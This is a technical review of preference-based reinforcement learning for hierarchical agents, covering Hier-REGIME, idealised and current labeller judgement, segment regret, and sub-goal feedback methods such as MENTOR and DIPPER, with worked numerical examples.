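The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the difference in reward. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same problem in earlier algorithms that train language models on comparisons collected during training. Some of these algorithms always compare the model's new answer with one from a fixed, weaker model. The new answer then wins consistently even if it is far from the best, so its trainers learn little about how to improve it. Chen and colleagues periodically replace the weaker model with the latest trained version, which keeps the two answers similar in quality. They prove that the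 number of comparisons needed then grows only polynomially with the range of rewards.

Their method is for answers to prompts, but trainers could use the same idea to link options. Suppose the best attempts at two options differ by 8, and the trainers can find three behaviours in between, spaced 2 apart. Measuring the four smaller differences and adding them takes about 610 comparisons, instead of the 11,900 needed to get the same precision by measuring the full difference directly.

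If the agent only has to choose between two options, a lopsided result is welcome, because a single answer is then nearly always right.

### Plans as the agent executes them, or as it should

An outline doesn't show how well the agent will write each section, so a person who compares two plans has to make an assumption about that. Yan and Lipton consider two assumptions. The person imagines that the agent will execute each option as it does now under current judgement, or perfectly under idealised judgement.

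The two can lead to opposite answers, for example if the agent writes better about B than about A, but a skilled writer would produce a better report about A.

| Report | Return if executed perfectly | Return as executed now |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 |

A person prefers A 73 per cent of the time when imagining perfect execution, but prefers B 88 per cent of the time when imagining how the agent performs now. Choosing A yields 2 less than choosing B if the agent will not improve further, but 1 more if it will eventually execute both options perfectly. Suppose the agent improves on both at the same rate, so that after a share *s* of the possible improvement A is worth 1 + 4s and B is worth 3 + s. A then becomes the better choice only after the agent has made two thirds of the improvement.

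Idealised judgement also misleads the agent about rewards, because the agent matches each answer to the features of the behaviour it actually produced. Suppose it has learned from low-level comparisons that its lack of skill lowers its reward by 4 on A and 1 on B. The person's answers show that A would be better by 1 with perfect execution, but the agent takes them to be about its present drafts. It concludes that perfect execution would make A better by 1 + 4 − 1 = 4. At present, A is actually worse by 2. Both of the agent's estimates are therefore too high by 3, the difference between the two reductions. The agent can't substitute the features of perfect drafts, because it is still learning what those look like.

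Yan and Lipton's Lemma 2 bounds this bias, which for each high-level comparison is the gap between the two plans under current execution minus the gap under perfect execution. With N_h high-level comparisons and N_l low-level ones, the squared biases sum to at most a constant times N_h/N_l. The typical bias in one comparison therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√N_l as the sub-policies improve, and adding high-level comparisons doesn't reduce it.

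Current judgement has no such bias, but it requires the person to know how well the agent executes every option in both plans, and to keep up with changes as the agent learns. Yan and Lipton suggest that AI assistance might supply this knowledge, but leave the method to future research.

### What people assume about an agent's skill

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues for a standard between these two, in which a person judges as if the agent will behave as well as training on the available comparisons can make it. Its example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if a person prefers it for that reason, an imperfect driver may learn to take it and go over the edge.

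If the person is wrong about the value of one action by δ, the trained policy provably loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ at 0.9, an error of 0.5 could lead to a loss of up to 5. The proof assumes that people compare single steps without mistakes and that the agent's policy is consistent with every answer.

Dandekar and colleagues also tested the idea with simulated labellers on a small grid with cliffs. They made the agent sometimes take a random action and varied how often the labellers believed it did so.

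| How often the agent acts at random | Return if labellers assume it never does | Return if labellers know the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Agents that acted at random more often did modestly better when labellers knew the true rate, but at 10 per cent, labellers who assumed that the agent never acted at random trained the better agent. Underestimating a good agent did more harm. When the agent never acted at random but labellers believed that it did so 10 per cent of the time, its return fell from 7.92 to 3.49. In this environment, at least, wrongly assuming perfection did fairly little harm.

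Real people's comparisons also depend on how skilled they believe the agent is. In the same paper, one group of participants first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. All three groups then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The analysis covered 138 people and used only answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving. This difference was small but statistically significant. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

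Trainers who ask for high-level comparisons without saying how well the agent executes its options may therefore get a mixture of judgements, some assuming the agent's current execution and others assuming ideal execution. Dandekar and colleagues recommend first showing labellers a representative sample of the agent's latest behaviour. In a hierarchy, this sample could be one recent attempt at each option, which is short enough to read.

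### Hier-REGIME

Yan and Lipton combine low-level and high-level comparisons in an algorithm called Hier-REGIME. It builds on REGIME, which Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. REGIME first learns how the environment responds to actions, then selects behaviours to compare, and only then collects people's answers. Labellers don't have to wait while the agent trains, and the number of answers needed depends on the number of reward features but not on the number of states or actions. Halving the error takes about four times as many answers.

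To decide what to compare, REGIME keeps a record of the pairs it has already chosen. Let x_i be the difference in features between the two behaviours in pair *i*. The record is the matrix

Σ = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + …,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. The uncertainty about a new pair with difference *x* is √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x), which is large if earlier pairs rarely differed in that direction. REGIME always picks the pair of policies with the largest uncertainty.

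Hier-REGIME does this once for the sub-policies and once for the high-level policy:

1. It starts with a simulator that predicts how the environment responds to each action.
2. It uses the simulator to find the two sub-policies whose difference is most uncertain, runs both, and asks a person which attempt is better. It repeats this N_l times.
3. It fits the reward weights to the answers and computes the best sub-policy for every sub-task.
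4. Keeping those sub-policies fixed, it finds the two high-level policies whose difference is most uncertain and asks a person to compare the resulting plans. It repeats this N_h times.
5. It fits the reward weights again and chooses the high-level policy with the highest predicted return.

The sub-policies no longer change in step 4, so the labeller has to learn only once how well the agent executes its options. This makes current judgement less work than it would be if both levels learned together.

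The simulator has to be very accurate. For a total error of ε, the appendix requires the simulator's error to be at most about ε/(d × H_h³ × H_l²), where *d* is the number of features. For a job with five sub-tasks of twenty steps, that is ε/(50,000 × d). This is easy to achieve for an essay, where adding a word to the text has only one possible result, but very hard for a robot.

### Does the low-level search compare different options?

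Yan and Lipton's paper is ambiguous about step 2. As printed, the search runs over the sub-policies of all sub-tasks together, so it can pair an attempt at one option with an attempt at another. But the proof of Proposition 1 covers only pairs from the same sub-task, and the formula for fitting the weights adds up the low-level comparisons separately for each sub-task.

The difference affects which question the agent asks first. In the two-argument example with features [care, A, B] and λ = 1, a careful and a careless draft of the same argument differ by [1, 0, 0], which has an uncertainty of 1. A careful draft of A and a careless draft of B differ by [1, 1, −1], which has an uncertainty of √3, or 1.73. The printed search would therefore start by comparing a draft of A with a draft of B. The person would prefer the draft of A 95 per cent of the time in World 1 and 27 per cent in World 2,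 so the agent could soon tell which argument to choose.

If the search may cross options, the high-level comparisons in step 4 are not needed to identify the best plan. For two plans of equal length, the difference D in the span condition splits into one part for each position in the plan:

D = [option 1 of the first plan − option 1 of the second] + [option 2 of the first − option 2 of the second] + …,

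where each entry stands for the features of that option at its best. Every bracket is a difference that a cross-option comparison can measure, so their sum always meets the span condition. This relies on linear rewards and on options that reach their goals, and Yan and Lipton assume both. Their claim that high-level feedback may be necessary therefore holds only if low-level comparisons stay within one sub-task. To match that claim, the search in step 2 would have to consider only pairs from the same sub-task.

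### Telling labellers to care about goals

In Hier-REGIME, reaching the goal is an additional feature with its own weight, κ. Yan and Lipton assume that trainers can raise this weight as far as necessary by instructing the labellers. κ must be at least as large as the bonus in Hier-UCB-VI, which is 200 for five sub-tasks of twenty steps.

Instructions can change how people compare behaviour, but not reliably. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, training people to follow a particular rule brought their answers close to that rule. When people applied their training to a new task, the effect disappeared for one of the two rules. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings but not in others. "Reject any attempt that misses the goal" is probably easier to follow than the rules in those experiments.

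But even a conscientious labeller could not produce a weight of 200. If two attempts differ only in whether they reach the goal, a labeller who wrongly prefers the failed one once in 100 comparisons has a weight of about 4.6 under the Bradley-Terry model. A weight of 200 would require fewer than one such mistake in 10^86 comparisons.

A weight this large also makes the guarantee nearly useless. Zhan and colleagues' bound on the number of comparisons includes the square of a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible return. If that return is 200, the squared factor has more than 170 digits. The bound covers the worst case, and two attempts that both reach the goal can still be close enough for a useful comparison. But the search favors pairs with large differences in features, so it may well choose pairs in which only one attempt reaches the goal, and the person's answer can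 then be predicted without asking.

A computer can check whether an attempt reached its goal, because the goal function is given in advance. Trainers could therefore add the bonus automatically, as Hier-UCB-VI does, and ask people to compare only attempts that succeeded. The weight of 200 would then not affect their answers.

The appendix also requires the weight to grow in proportion to 1/ε as the target error ε shrinks. A calculation suggests that this growth is unnecessary. Let C be a weight at which the best sub-policy already reaches the goal every time. A sub-policy that misses the goal with probability *q* can gain at most C × q in other rewards. With a larger weight κ, its total reward is at least (κ − C) × q below that of the best sub-policy. If low-level learning reduces that shortfall to R, then *q* is at most R/(κ − C). With enough comparisons, R approaches zero, and so does *q*,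 even though κ stays the same.

Zhan and colleagues propose avoiding very large differences in another way, by having a person compare two actions in the same state and assume that the agent will act as well as possible afterwards. In a hierarchy, the question could be which option the agent should take next if everything after it went perfectly. The exponential factor then depends on the largest loss of return that one wrong choice can cause. If that loss is 3, the factor is about 22, whereas for a total return of 100 it is about 3 × 10^43. However, the person has to judge an idealised agent, which biases the feedback if the real agent's execution is poor.

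### How fast the error falls

Yan and Lipton's Corollary 1 shows how the regret bound falls with more comparisons. The last two columns show how many times as much data would halve each part of the bound.

| Feedback | Bound on regret, without constants | Low-level data | High-level data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level and idealised high-level | N_l^(−1/4) + N_h^(−1/2) | 16 times | 4 times |
| Low-level and current high-level | N_l^(−1/2) + N_h^(−1/2) | 4 times | 4 times |
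| Low-level only, where it is sufficient | N_l^(−1/2) | 4 times | none |

They conclude that current judgement is harder for people but needs less data, and that trainers should collect high-level comparisons only where low-level ones are not enough.

The fourth root in the first row seems to come from a loose step in the proof. The error in the fitted weights comes from chance in the person's answers and from the bias of idealised judgement. The bound on the squared error has a term for each and a term for their product, which produces the fourth root. But the square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, so the proof could drop the product term. The first row would then read N_l^(−1/2) + N_h^(−1/2), like the second, and 4 times the low-level data would be enough instead of 16. The example of the two reports supports this, since the agent's estimates were wrong by exactly the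 bias, not by its square root.

With this correction, the bounds no longer give current judgement an advantage, except perhaps in their constants. The choice depends on which assumption about skill is easier to get right. Idealised judgement becomes accurate as the agent approaches perfect execution, but it stays biased if the agent cannot reach it. Current judgement is unbiased only if the labeller knows how well the agent performs. If the labeller consistently overrates the agent's work on A, more comparisons will not correct the mistake.

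### Finding informative pairs in practice

REGIME's search for the most uncertain pair of policies is also computationally hard. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that it amounts to maximising a convex function, which is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. The search is hard even in small environments whose workings the agent knows completely. Hier-REGIME has to solve this problem at both levels.

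Their own algorithm draws reward weights at random instead of running the search, with more variation where the answers so far leave more uncertainty. It trains a policy on these weights with an ordinary reinforcement learning method, then pairs that policy's behaviour with that of the best policy according to the current estimate. After collecting a batch of pairs, it selects the ones worth showing to a person, who can label the whole selection at once.

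The algorithm selects pairs to make the determinant of Σ as large as possible. Adding a pair with difference *x* multiplies the determinant by 1 + xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x. Suppose a person has already compared careful and careless drafts of A 100 times, and λ is 1. Another such comparison multiplies the determinant by 1.01, while comparing a careful draft of A with a careful draft of B multiplies it by 3. If the batch contained pairs from different options, the algorithm would choose one of those first. It stops once the chosen pairs are as informative, by this measure, as labelling every pair in the batch once.

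Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, using scripted preferences instead of human ones. Their algorithms did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. They used at most 150 comparisons, while the ordinary method used nearly five million reward values. The version that selected which pairs to compare needed the fewest comparisons. The task is simple and has no hierarchy, though, and in the worst case selecting pairs doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed.

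The determinant also doesn't account for how predictable an answer is. A pair in which only one attempt reaches its goal counts as informative because the features differ, even if everyone would give the same answer. Trainers who use this method in a hierarchy would benefit from removing such pairs from the batch first.

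## Does it matter what standard the person judges by?

The results so far assume that people compare the rewards earned within the two stretches of behaviour they see. People may instead judge whether the agent made good decisions, and Knox and colleagues found that this describes real answers better. Which standard people use matters when they compare different options, but not when they compare behaviour within one sub-task.

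### Segment regret

Suppose an agent starts four moves from its goal and loses 1 point per move until it gets there. One clip shows two moves towards the goal, and another shows two moves away from it. Both clips earn −2, so a person who only adds up rewards is indifferent between them, although most people would probably prefer the first.

Segment regret measures how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of optimal decisions. Let V(s) be the highest expected return from state *s* to the end of the job, and Q(s, a) the highest expected return after taking action *a* in that state. The segment regret of a behaviour *x* is the sum over its steps

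regret(x) = Σ_t [V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t)].

Each term is zero if the action was one of the best available and positive otherwise. If chance plays no part, the values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

regret(x) = V(start) − [G(x) + V(end)].

The first clip has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and the second has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. The probability of preferring *x* to *y* is the logistic function of regret(y) − regret(x), so the person almost always picks the first clip.

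Knox and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that unlimited comparisons by regret identify the optimal policies. The person only has to prefer the behaviour with lower regret more than half the time, and to be indifferent when the regrets are equal. The answers then rank all behaviours by regret. The top-ranked behaviours have zero regret, so they contain only optimal actions, and every optimal action appears in at least one of them. Two reward functions that produce the same answers therefore have the same optimal policies. This holds even for people who never err, so regret comparisons identify the optimal policies in the cases with gambles and long detours, where errorless comparisons of summed reward fail to do so.

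The theorem requires people to compare every possible pair of segments of the chosen length, including pairs from different sub-tasks.

### Why the theorem does not rescue comparisons within a sub-task

Two attempts at the same sub-task start in the same state and, if both succeed, end in the same state. Without chance events, the difference in their regret is

regret(y) − regret(x) = [V(start) − G(y) − V(end)] − [V(start) − G(x) − V(end)] = G(x) − G(y).

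This is the difference in summed reward, so the option offset cancels as before. The table gives the segment regret of the four drafts, first with the agent's choice of argument included in the segment and then with the segment starting just after that choice.

| Draft | With the choice, World 1 | With the choice, World 2 | After the choice, both worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, careful | 0 | 2 | 0 |
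| A, careless | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B, careful | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, careless | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The two drafts of B differ by 1 in every column, so the person chooses the careful one with probability 0.731 in both worlds. The same cancellation occurs under any standard that equals the summed reward plus an amount that depends only on where the behaviour starts and ends.

Segment regret can make cross-option comparisons less informative. In World 1, a person who judges by summed reward prefers the careful draft of A to the careful draft of B 88 per cent of the time. A person who judges by segment regret, and considers only what the agent did after choosing an argument, is indifferent in both worlds, because each draft is the best possible one for its argument. Trainers who want to learn which argument is better would have to make clear that they are also asking about the choice of argument.

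### When segment regret reveals more

If two behaviours end in different states, preferences based on this standard can reveal what those states are worth later. In the maze with a north door and a south door, the careful walks to the two doors earn the same reward, but the rooms beyond the doors differ in value. In World 1, the walk north has a regret of 0 and the walk south has a regret of 2, so the person prefers the walk north 88 per cent of the time. In World 2, the person prefers it 12 per cent of the time.

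This can happen even within a sub-task if one attempt misses its goal and leaves by the wrong door. But if trainers tell people to reject every attempt that misses its goal, as Hier-REGIME requires, the answers no longer show which door is better.

A mistaken choice of option can also affect the person's preference when both segments come from that option. Suppose one segment covers the choice of B and the first two steps of a careful draft, and the other covers the last two steps. Their summed rewards are equal in both worlds. In World 1, the first segment has a regret of 2 because it includes the mistake of choosing B, and the later segment has a regret of 0. In World 2, both regrets are 0. The person therefore prefers the later segment 88 per cent of the time in World 1 and half the time in World 2.

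The agent can learn from this which argument is better, but only because the person already knows. To work out the regret of choosing B, the person needs to know that the best report on A would have earned 3. If people can judge short stretches but not whole jobs, they may not know this.

### How people judged a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested both standards with their delivery game, after teaching people its rules and rewards. The agent is a van that earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move costs 1 dollar, or 2 on brick, and the van also makes small gains from coins and losses from roadblocks. After playing the game, participants compared pairs of three-move segments. The researchers chose many of the pairs so that the two standards favoured different segments.

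They recruited 143 people. They excluded 58 for poor answers to questions about the rules, and another 35 for preferring a collision with a sheep to avoiding one. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 comparisons.

The table shows how well each standard predicted answers that were not used in fitting. The last column converts the prediction error into the typical probability that the model gave to a person's actual answer.

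| Standard | Prediction error | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 54% |
| Segment regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Fitted mixture | 0.548 | 58% |

Segment regret improved on the coin toss about 1.6 times as much as summed reward did, but it still left most of the variation unexplained. The mixture weighted the segment's rewards, the value of its end state and the value of its start state separately. With the weight on rewards set to 1, the end state's weight was 0.94 and the start state's was −0.53, whereas segment regret would make them 1 and −1. People thus gave the end state's value almost as much weight as segment regret does, but gave the start state's value only about half as much.

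The researchers also learned rewards from the answers and scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is moving at random and 1 is optimal. With about 180 comparisons or more, both standards always led to near-optimal policies. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, segment regret did so more often.

The gap was much larger in the first batch of data, before the researchers added pairs that ended at different times. Learning by segment regret scored 0.999, and learning by summed reward scored −12.7.

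The short and long answers in the earlier example show why segment regret can help here. The careful short answer earns 0.8 more than the first two sentences of the careful long answer in both worlds. But its regret is lower by 0.5 in World 1 and higher by 1 in World 2, because segment regret also depends on the three sentences still to come.

### Newer tests

Later experiments with the same game support the finding that people look beyond the rewards in a segment. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* found that showing people each segment's summed reward or regret moved their answers towards the measure shown, with about 40 people in each group. In its experiment on question wording, which had nine people per group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" produced a small but significant shift towards summed reward, while asking which path reflected "better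 decision-making" had no significant effect.

One reason may be that people already tend to judge decisions. In a second game, with a spaceship instead of a van, the judgments of people without special training matched segment regret more closely than the judgments of people trained to add up rewards matched summed reward.

Some researchers have adopted similar assumptions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the change in expected return to simulate human answers. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge an unfinished chain of reasoning by how they expect it to continue and how it compares with the alternatives. They report that training on this assumption improves results on mathematics problems and human preference data. This evidence is indirect,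 because better training results do not show how the labellers reached their answers.

The delivery game is also an easy case. Its players knew the rewards and could see the whole map, so they could estimate what would happen after a segment. The experiments show that people consider the future when they can foresee it, but they don't show that people can do so in a long job.

### When the learner assumes the wrong standard

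If people compare different options, the learner has to interpret their answers by the standard they use. Suppose going north in a maze earns a reward of 3 on the walk and 1 in the room beyond, while going south earns 1 on the walk and 2.5 in the room. North is better, with a total of 4 against 3.5. People compare the two walks with each other and the two rooms with each other, and the learner assumes that they judge by summed reward. The table shows the learner's estimate of how much better north is than south.

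| How people actually judge | From the walks | From the rooms | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Segment regret | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reward plus value of end state | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| The same, minus half the value of start state | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

The learner chooses correctly in the first two cases. In the third, it counts the rooms twice, once when people judge the walks by where they lead and again when they judge the rooms themselves. Segment regret avoids this by subtracting the value of each room at its start. People in the delivery game subtracted only about half that value, and a learner that misread their answers would wrongly go south here.

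*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of misreading when people judge by segment regret. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study it when people judge by reward plus later value. In their example, an agent spends most of its time in a waiting state that gives no reward and is hard to leave. From there it can reach a stepping stone, which gives a reward of −1, and then a prize, after which it returns to the waiting state. People value the stepping stone because it leads to the prize. A learner that mistakes this value for reward can stay on the stepping stone forever and get the worst possible average reward, −1 per step. Marklund et al. prove that this happens even with unlimited comparisons of single moves, as long as the prize is large enough. If the waiting state is very hard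 to leave, a prize slightly above 1 is enough.

### Mistaken beliefs about the future

Segment regret also assumes that people know the value of each state. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a person who wrongly believes a robot can leave a grid on the left and reappear on the right. The person approves of a move left because it looks like a shortcut to treasure. A learning algorithm that uses the real layout, and is designed on the assumption that the person knows it too, may infer that the left side is rewarding in itself.

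They solve this by treating the reward and the person's estimate of later value as separate unknowns and learning both. They simulated two people with the same goal on a 5-by-5 grid, one of whom believed the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same rewards from both people's answers. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1.

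Learning was faster when the two behaviours being compared ended in the same state, because the person's beliefs about what would happen next then cancelled out. Comparisons within a sub-task have the same advantage for learning how to carry out an option.

People may also not know what the best policy would do next. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes instead that people estimate how the policy they are watching would continue. This resembles current judgement of plans, where people imagine the agent's present level of skill. In the maze, a person who sees a careful walk and a careless walk to the north door might expect the same care, or lack of it, in the next room. The careful walk then seems better by 2 instead of 1 in both worlds, so the comparison still doesn't show which door to choose.

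### Mistaken beliefs about what the agent did

A person can also misunderstand the behaviour itself. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had succeeded when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. A learner with access to the evaluators' beliefs could treat their approval as evidence that grasping is good.

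Lang and Forré represent the actual behaviour and the person's belief about it as lists of features. The person's rating is the weighted sum of the believed features, while the true return uses the actual ones. The ratings determine all true returns if the actual features of every possible behaviour lie in the span of the believed features. This is similar to the span condition for comparisons, except that the span is taken over believed features instead of actual ones.

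They illustrate this with a person who rates computer code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The person misses a vulnerability in one sample. If the person notices none in the other samples either, the learner can't tell from the ratings how bad vulnerabilities are, and may even reward them. Adding one sample with a vulnerability that the person does notice solves the problem. The learner can work out from the new rating how much weight the person gives to vulnerabilities, and use that to correct the rating of the first sample.

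Knowing the person's beliefs does not by itself recover a missing option offset. If the person correctly sees that two drafts are both about B, they still believe the drafts differ only in care. But if we knew that the person had mistaken one careful draft of B for a draft of A, their comparison of it with another careful draft of B would show which argument they think is better.

To use such mistakes, the learner would need an accurate model of what the person believes. Lang and Forré require only a model flexible enough to represent every combination of true returns and ratings that the person's actual beliefs allow. If the ratings determine all returns under this flexible model, the learner can use it instead of the exact model. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the idea on human evaluators.

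## How have hierarchical agents been given feedback on their high-level choices?

Yan and Lipton's paper contains no experiments, but other researchers have built hierarchical agents that learn from feedback on their high-level choices. In most of these systems an option is a sub-goal, meaning a state the agent should reach next. The feedback comes from people in some experiments and from scripts in others.

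### An expert who names the right sub-goal

*Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) has an expert correct the agent's high-level choices first. The agent attempts the whole task, and the expert steps in only if it fails. The expert names the right sub-goal at each point where the agent chose one, then goes through the attempt in order up to the first mistake. If the agent chose the right sub-goal but didn't reach it, the expert labels the correct action at every step of that sub-task. If the agent chose the wrong sub-goal, the expert labels no steps from there on, because the agent should never have started that sub-task.

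This saves a lot of labelling. Suppose it takes one unit of effort to label a step or sub-goal, or to check whether the agent reached a sub-goal. For an essay of ten 100-word arguments, one round of corrections takes at most 120 units: 10 to label the sub-goals, 10 to check them and 100 to label the words of one argument. Labelling every word in the essay would take 1,000.

Le and colleagues tested the method in mazes of 16 rooms, where the openings between rooms changed each time and the shortest route took at least 45 steps. The agent's success rate in new mazes approached 100 per cent in fewer than 1,000 episodes. It did better than agents that imitated the expert without a hierarchy, with only a fraction of the step-by-step labels they needed.

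In another version, the expert labels only sub-goals, and the agent learns the steps by trial and error from an automatic reward for reaching each one. The researchers tried this on the first room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must fetch a key and open a door. Completing the room takes four sub-goals and more than 200 actions. The agent learned the first three sub-goals quickly and the door more slowly. A similar hierarchical agent, which had no expert and learned its high-level choices from the game's score, largely failed to learn even the second sub-goal. Le and colleagues attribute this to bad sub-goals filling its memory with irrelevant experience. Poor high-level choices can therefore also slow low-level learning, an effect that Yan and Lipton's proposition leaves out.

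One such label would be enough to decide between arguments A and B. But the expert has to know the right option, which a comparison doesn't require. Le and colleagues suggest preferences as a weaker kind of feedback for future work.

### Comparing the outcomes of different grasps

Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues used human preferences to train a grasping robot in *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. The robot chooses a type of grasp, such as a pinch, and then a motion to carry it out. After each attempt it records a few features of the outcome, such as how far the object moved, and a person can compare this outcome with another. Outcomes from all grasp types go into one pool, so a person can compare outcomes from different high-level options.

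The robot uses these answers to learn one reward function for outcomes. It uses that function to train a separate model for each type of grasp. Each model predicts the reward of a motion before the robot tries it. The robot chooses the grasp with the highest predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. To save labour, it asks for a comparison only if the answer is likely to change the reward function by more than a set amount.

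The reward function depends on the recorded outcome but not on the type of grasp. If people preferred pinch grasps for a reason the recorded features missed, the robot couldn't learn that preference, however many comparisons they made. Pinsler and colleagues tested the method on a toy task and on simulated grasping, with a script in place of the person. The script compared successive outcomes, so when the robot switched between two types of grasp, it could compare an outcome from one with an outcome from the other.

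### People who compare sub-goals

A person can also compare sub-goals without seeing the agent pursue them. In *MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the person compares two pairs, each made up of a state and the sub-goal the agent chose there, and says which choice is better for reaching the final goal. MENTOR fits a reward model to the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula and uses it to train the high-level policy. The low level gets an automatic reward for reaching each sub-goal and no human feedback.

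Zhou and colleagues expected people to favour sub-goals close to the final goal, even if the agent could not yet reach them. This is the weakness of idealised judgement, where people assume perfect execution. MENTOR therefore penalises sub-goals that are too far from the agent's current position. The distance limit grows when the low level succeeds often and shrinks when it keeps failing. People can then judge where the agent should go without knowing how skilled it is.

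The researchers tested MENTOR on five simulated robot-arm tasks and a four-room maze. A script supplied most of the labels. The table shows how many episodes the agent needed to reach a 100 per cent success rate, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Total labels | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,522 |
| 10 every 100 episodes | about 180 | 1,820 |
| 50 every 25 episodes | about 2,800 | 1,406 |

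The first 180 labels nearly halved the training time, while using about 15 times as many reduced it by only another 23 per cent. The agent without labels also succeeded in the end, so it must have had some other way to find good sub-goals. In Yan and Lipton's construction, by contrast, the labels are the agent's only source of information about which option is better.

In the robot tasks, the script labeled the sub-goal closer to the final goal as the better one. In the maze, walls would have made straight-line distance misleading, so the researchers wrote the correct order of the rooms into the script's scoring. The maze labels therefore contained the solution to the high-level problem.

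In the two tasks with human labels, those labels disagreed with the script's 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Agents trained on the human labels still learned at a similar rate, but this result comes from a single run per task. MENTOR learned faster than the methods it was compared with, including PEBBLE, which learns from preferences without a hierarchy and rarely made much progress.

### Scripts that compare whole plans

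Singh, Suttle and colleagues (2024) considered it impractical to collect enough human comparisons, so their system, *PIPER*, uses a script instead. The script compares plans, recorded as sequences of states and sub-goals. It checks after each sub-task whether the agent is close to the final goal, and prefers the plan for which this is true more often. Early in training, most plans never get close to the goal, so they tie. The script therefore also picks a state that one of the plans did reach, treats it as the final goal and compares the plans again.

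PIPER learns a reward model from these comparisons and uses it to replace the rewards in the high level's stored experience. It also favours sub-goals that the low level is predicted to reach. Singh and colleagues report success rates above 50 per cent on difficult robot tasks where most other methods made little progress.

Its successor, DIPPER, drops the reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*, Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) train the high-level policy directly to make the sub-goals in the preferred plan more likely and those in the other plan less likely. They add a term that discourages sub-goals on which the low-level policy still falls short of its best performance, and the system did worse without it.

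DIPPER used about 10,000 scripted comparisons for each of four simulated tasks. In the three harder tasks (picking up a block, pushing a block and operating a kitchen), its success rates were the highest, up to 40 per cent above those of earlier methods. The earlier methods included PIPER (without the substitute goals) and a version of preference learning without a hierarchy. For these three tasks, Singh and colleagues gave the low level of every system one human demonstration. In the easier maze task, three hierarchical methods that don't use preferences did better than DIPPER.

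People may be able to make ten thousand comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that comparing short video clips took people three to five seconds on average, and at that rate ten thousand comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours. Judging whole plans would take longer.

Singh and colleagues argue that their labels stay valid during training because they do not depend on the low level's behaviour. However, the labels stay valid only as judgements of the recorded attempts. The script compares the states that the agent reached, which depend on how well the low level performed at the time. If A would make the better report with perfect execution but the agent currently writes better about B, an early comparison favours B. If that comparison stays in the data after the agent has mastered both, it still pushes the agent towards B, the worse plan.

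### Rewards written from instructions

People can also state a high-level preference in words. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, used the language model GPT-4o to turn written instructions into code for two reward functions. The high-level function scores the choice of the next sub-task and can take the previous one into account. The low-level function scores each action given the current sub-task. The agent trains on these rewards and the ordinary rewards for completing the task.

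They compared this with a single reward function, also written by GPT-4o, that depends only on the current state and action. Both methods received instructions about what to do and how to do it. The table shows the percentage of policies that followed the high-level instruction as well as possible. For the two methods with written rewards, it counts only policies that completed the task.

| Task and high-level instruction | Task reward only | Single written reward | Separate written rewards |
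|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue: finish one type of supply before starting another | 20% | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| Household: alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Kitchen: chop ingredients in a given order | 0% | 10% | 92.9% |

In the rescue task, the single reward did quite well on the low-level instruction to avoid hazards while carrying supplies, with 62.5 per cent of its policies following it fully. On the high-level instruction, it did no better than the task reward alone. Ratings from thirty people who watched videos of the rescue and kitchen agents showed a similar pattern. Agents with separate rewards averaged 4.76 out of 5 for following the high-level instruction in the rescue task and 4.47 in the kitchen, against 2.42 and 1.70 for agents with a single reward.

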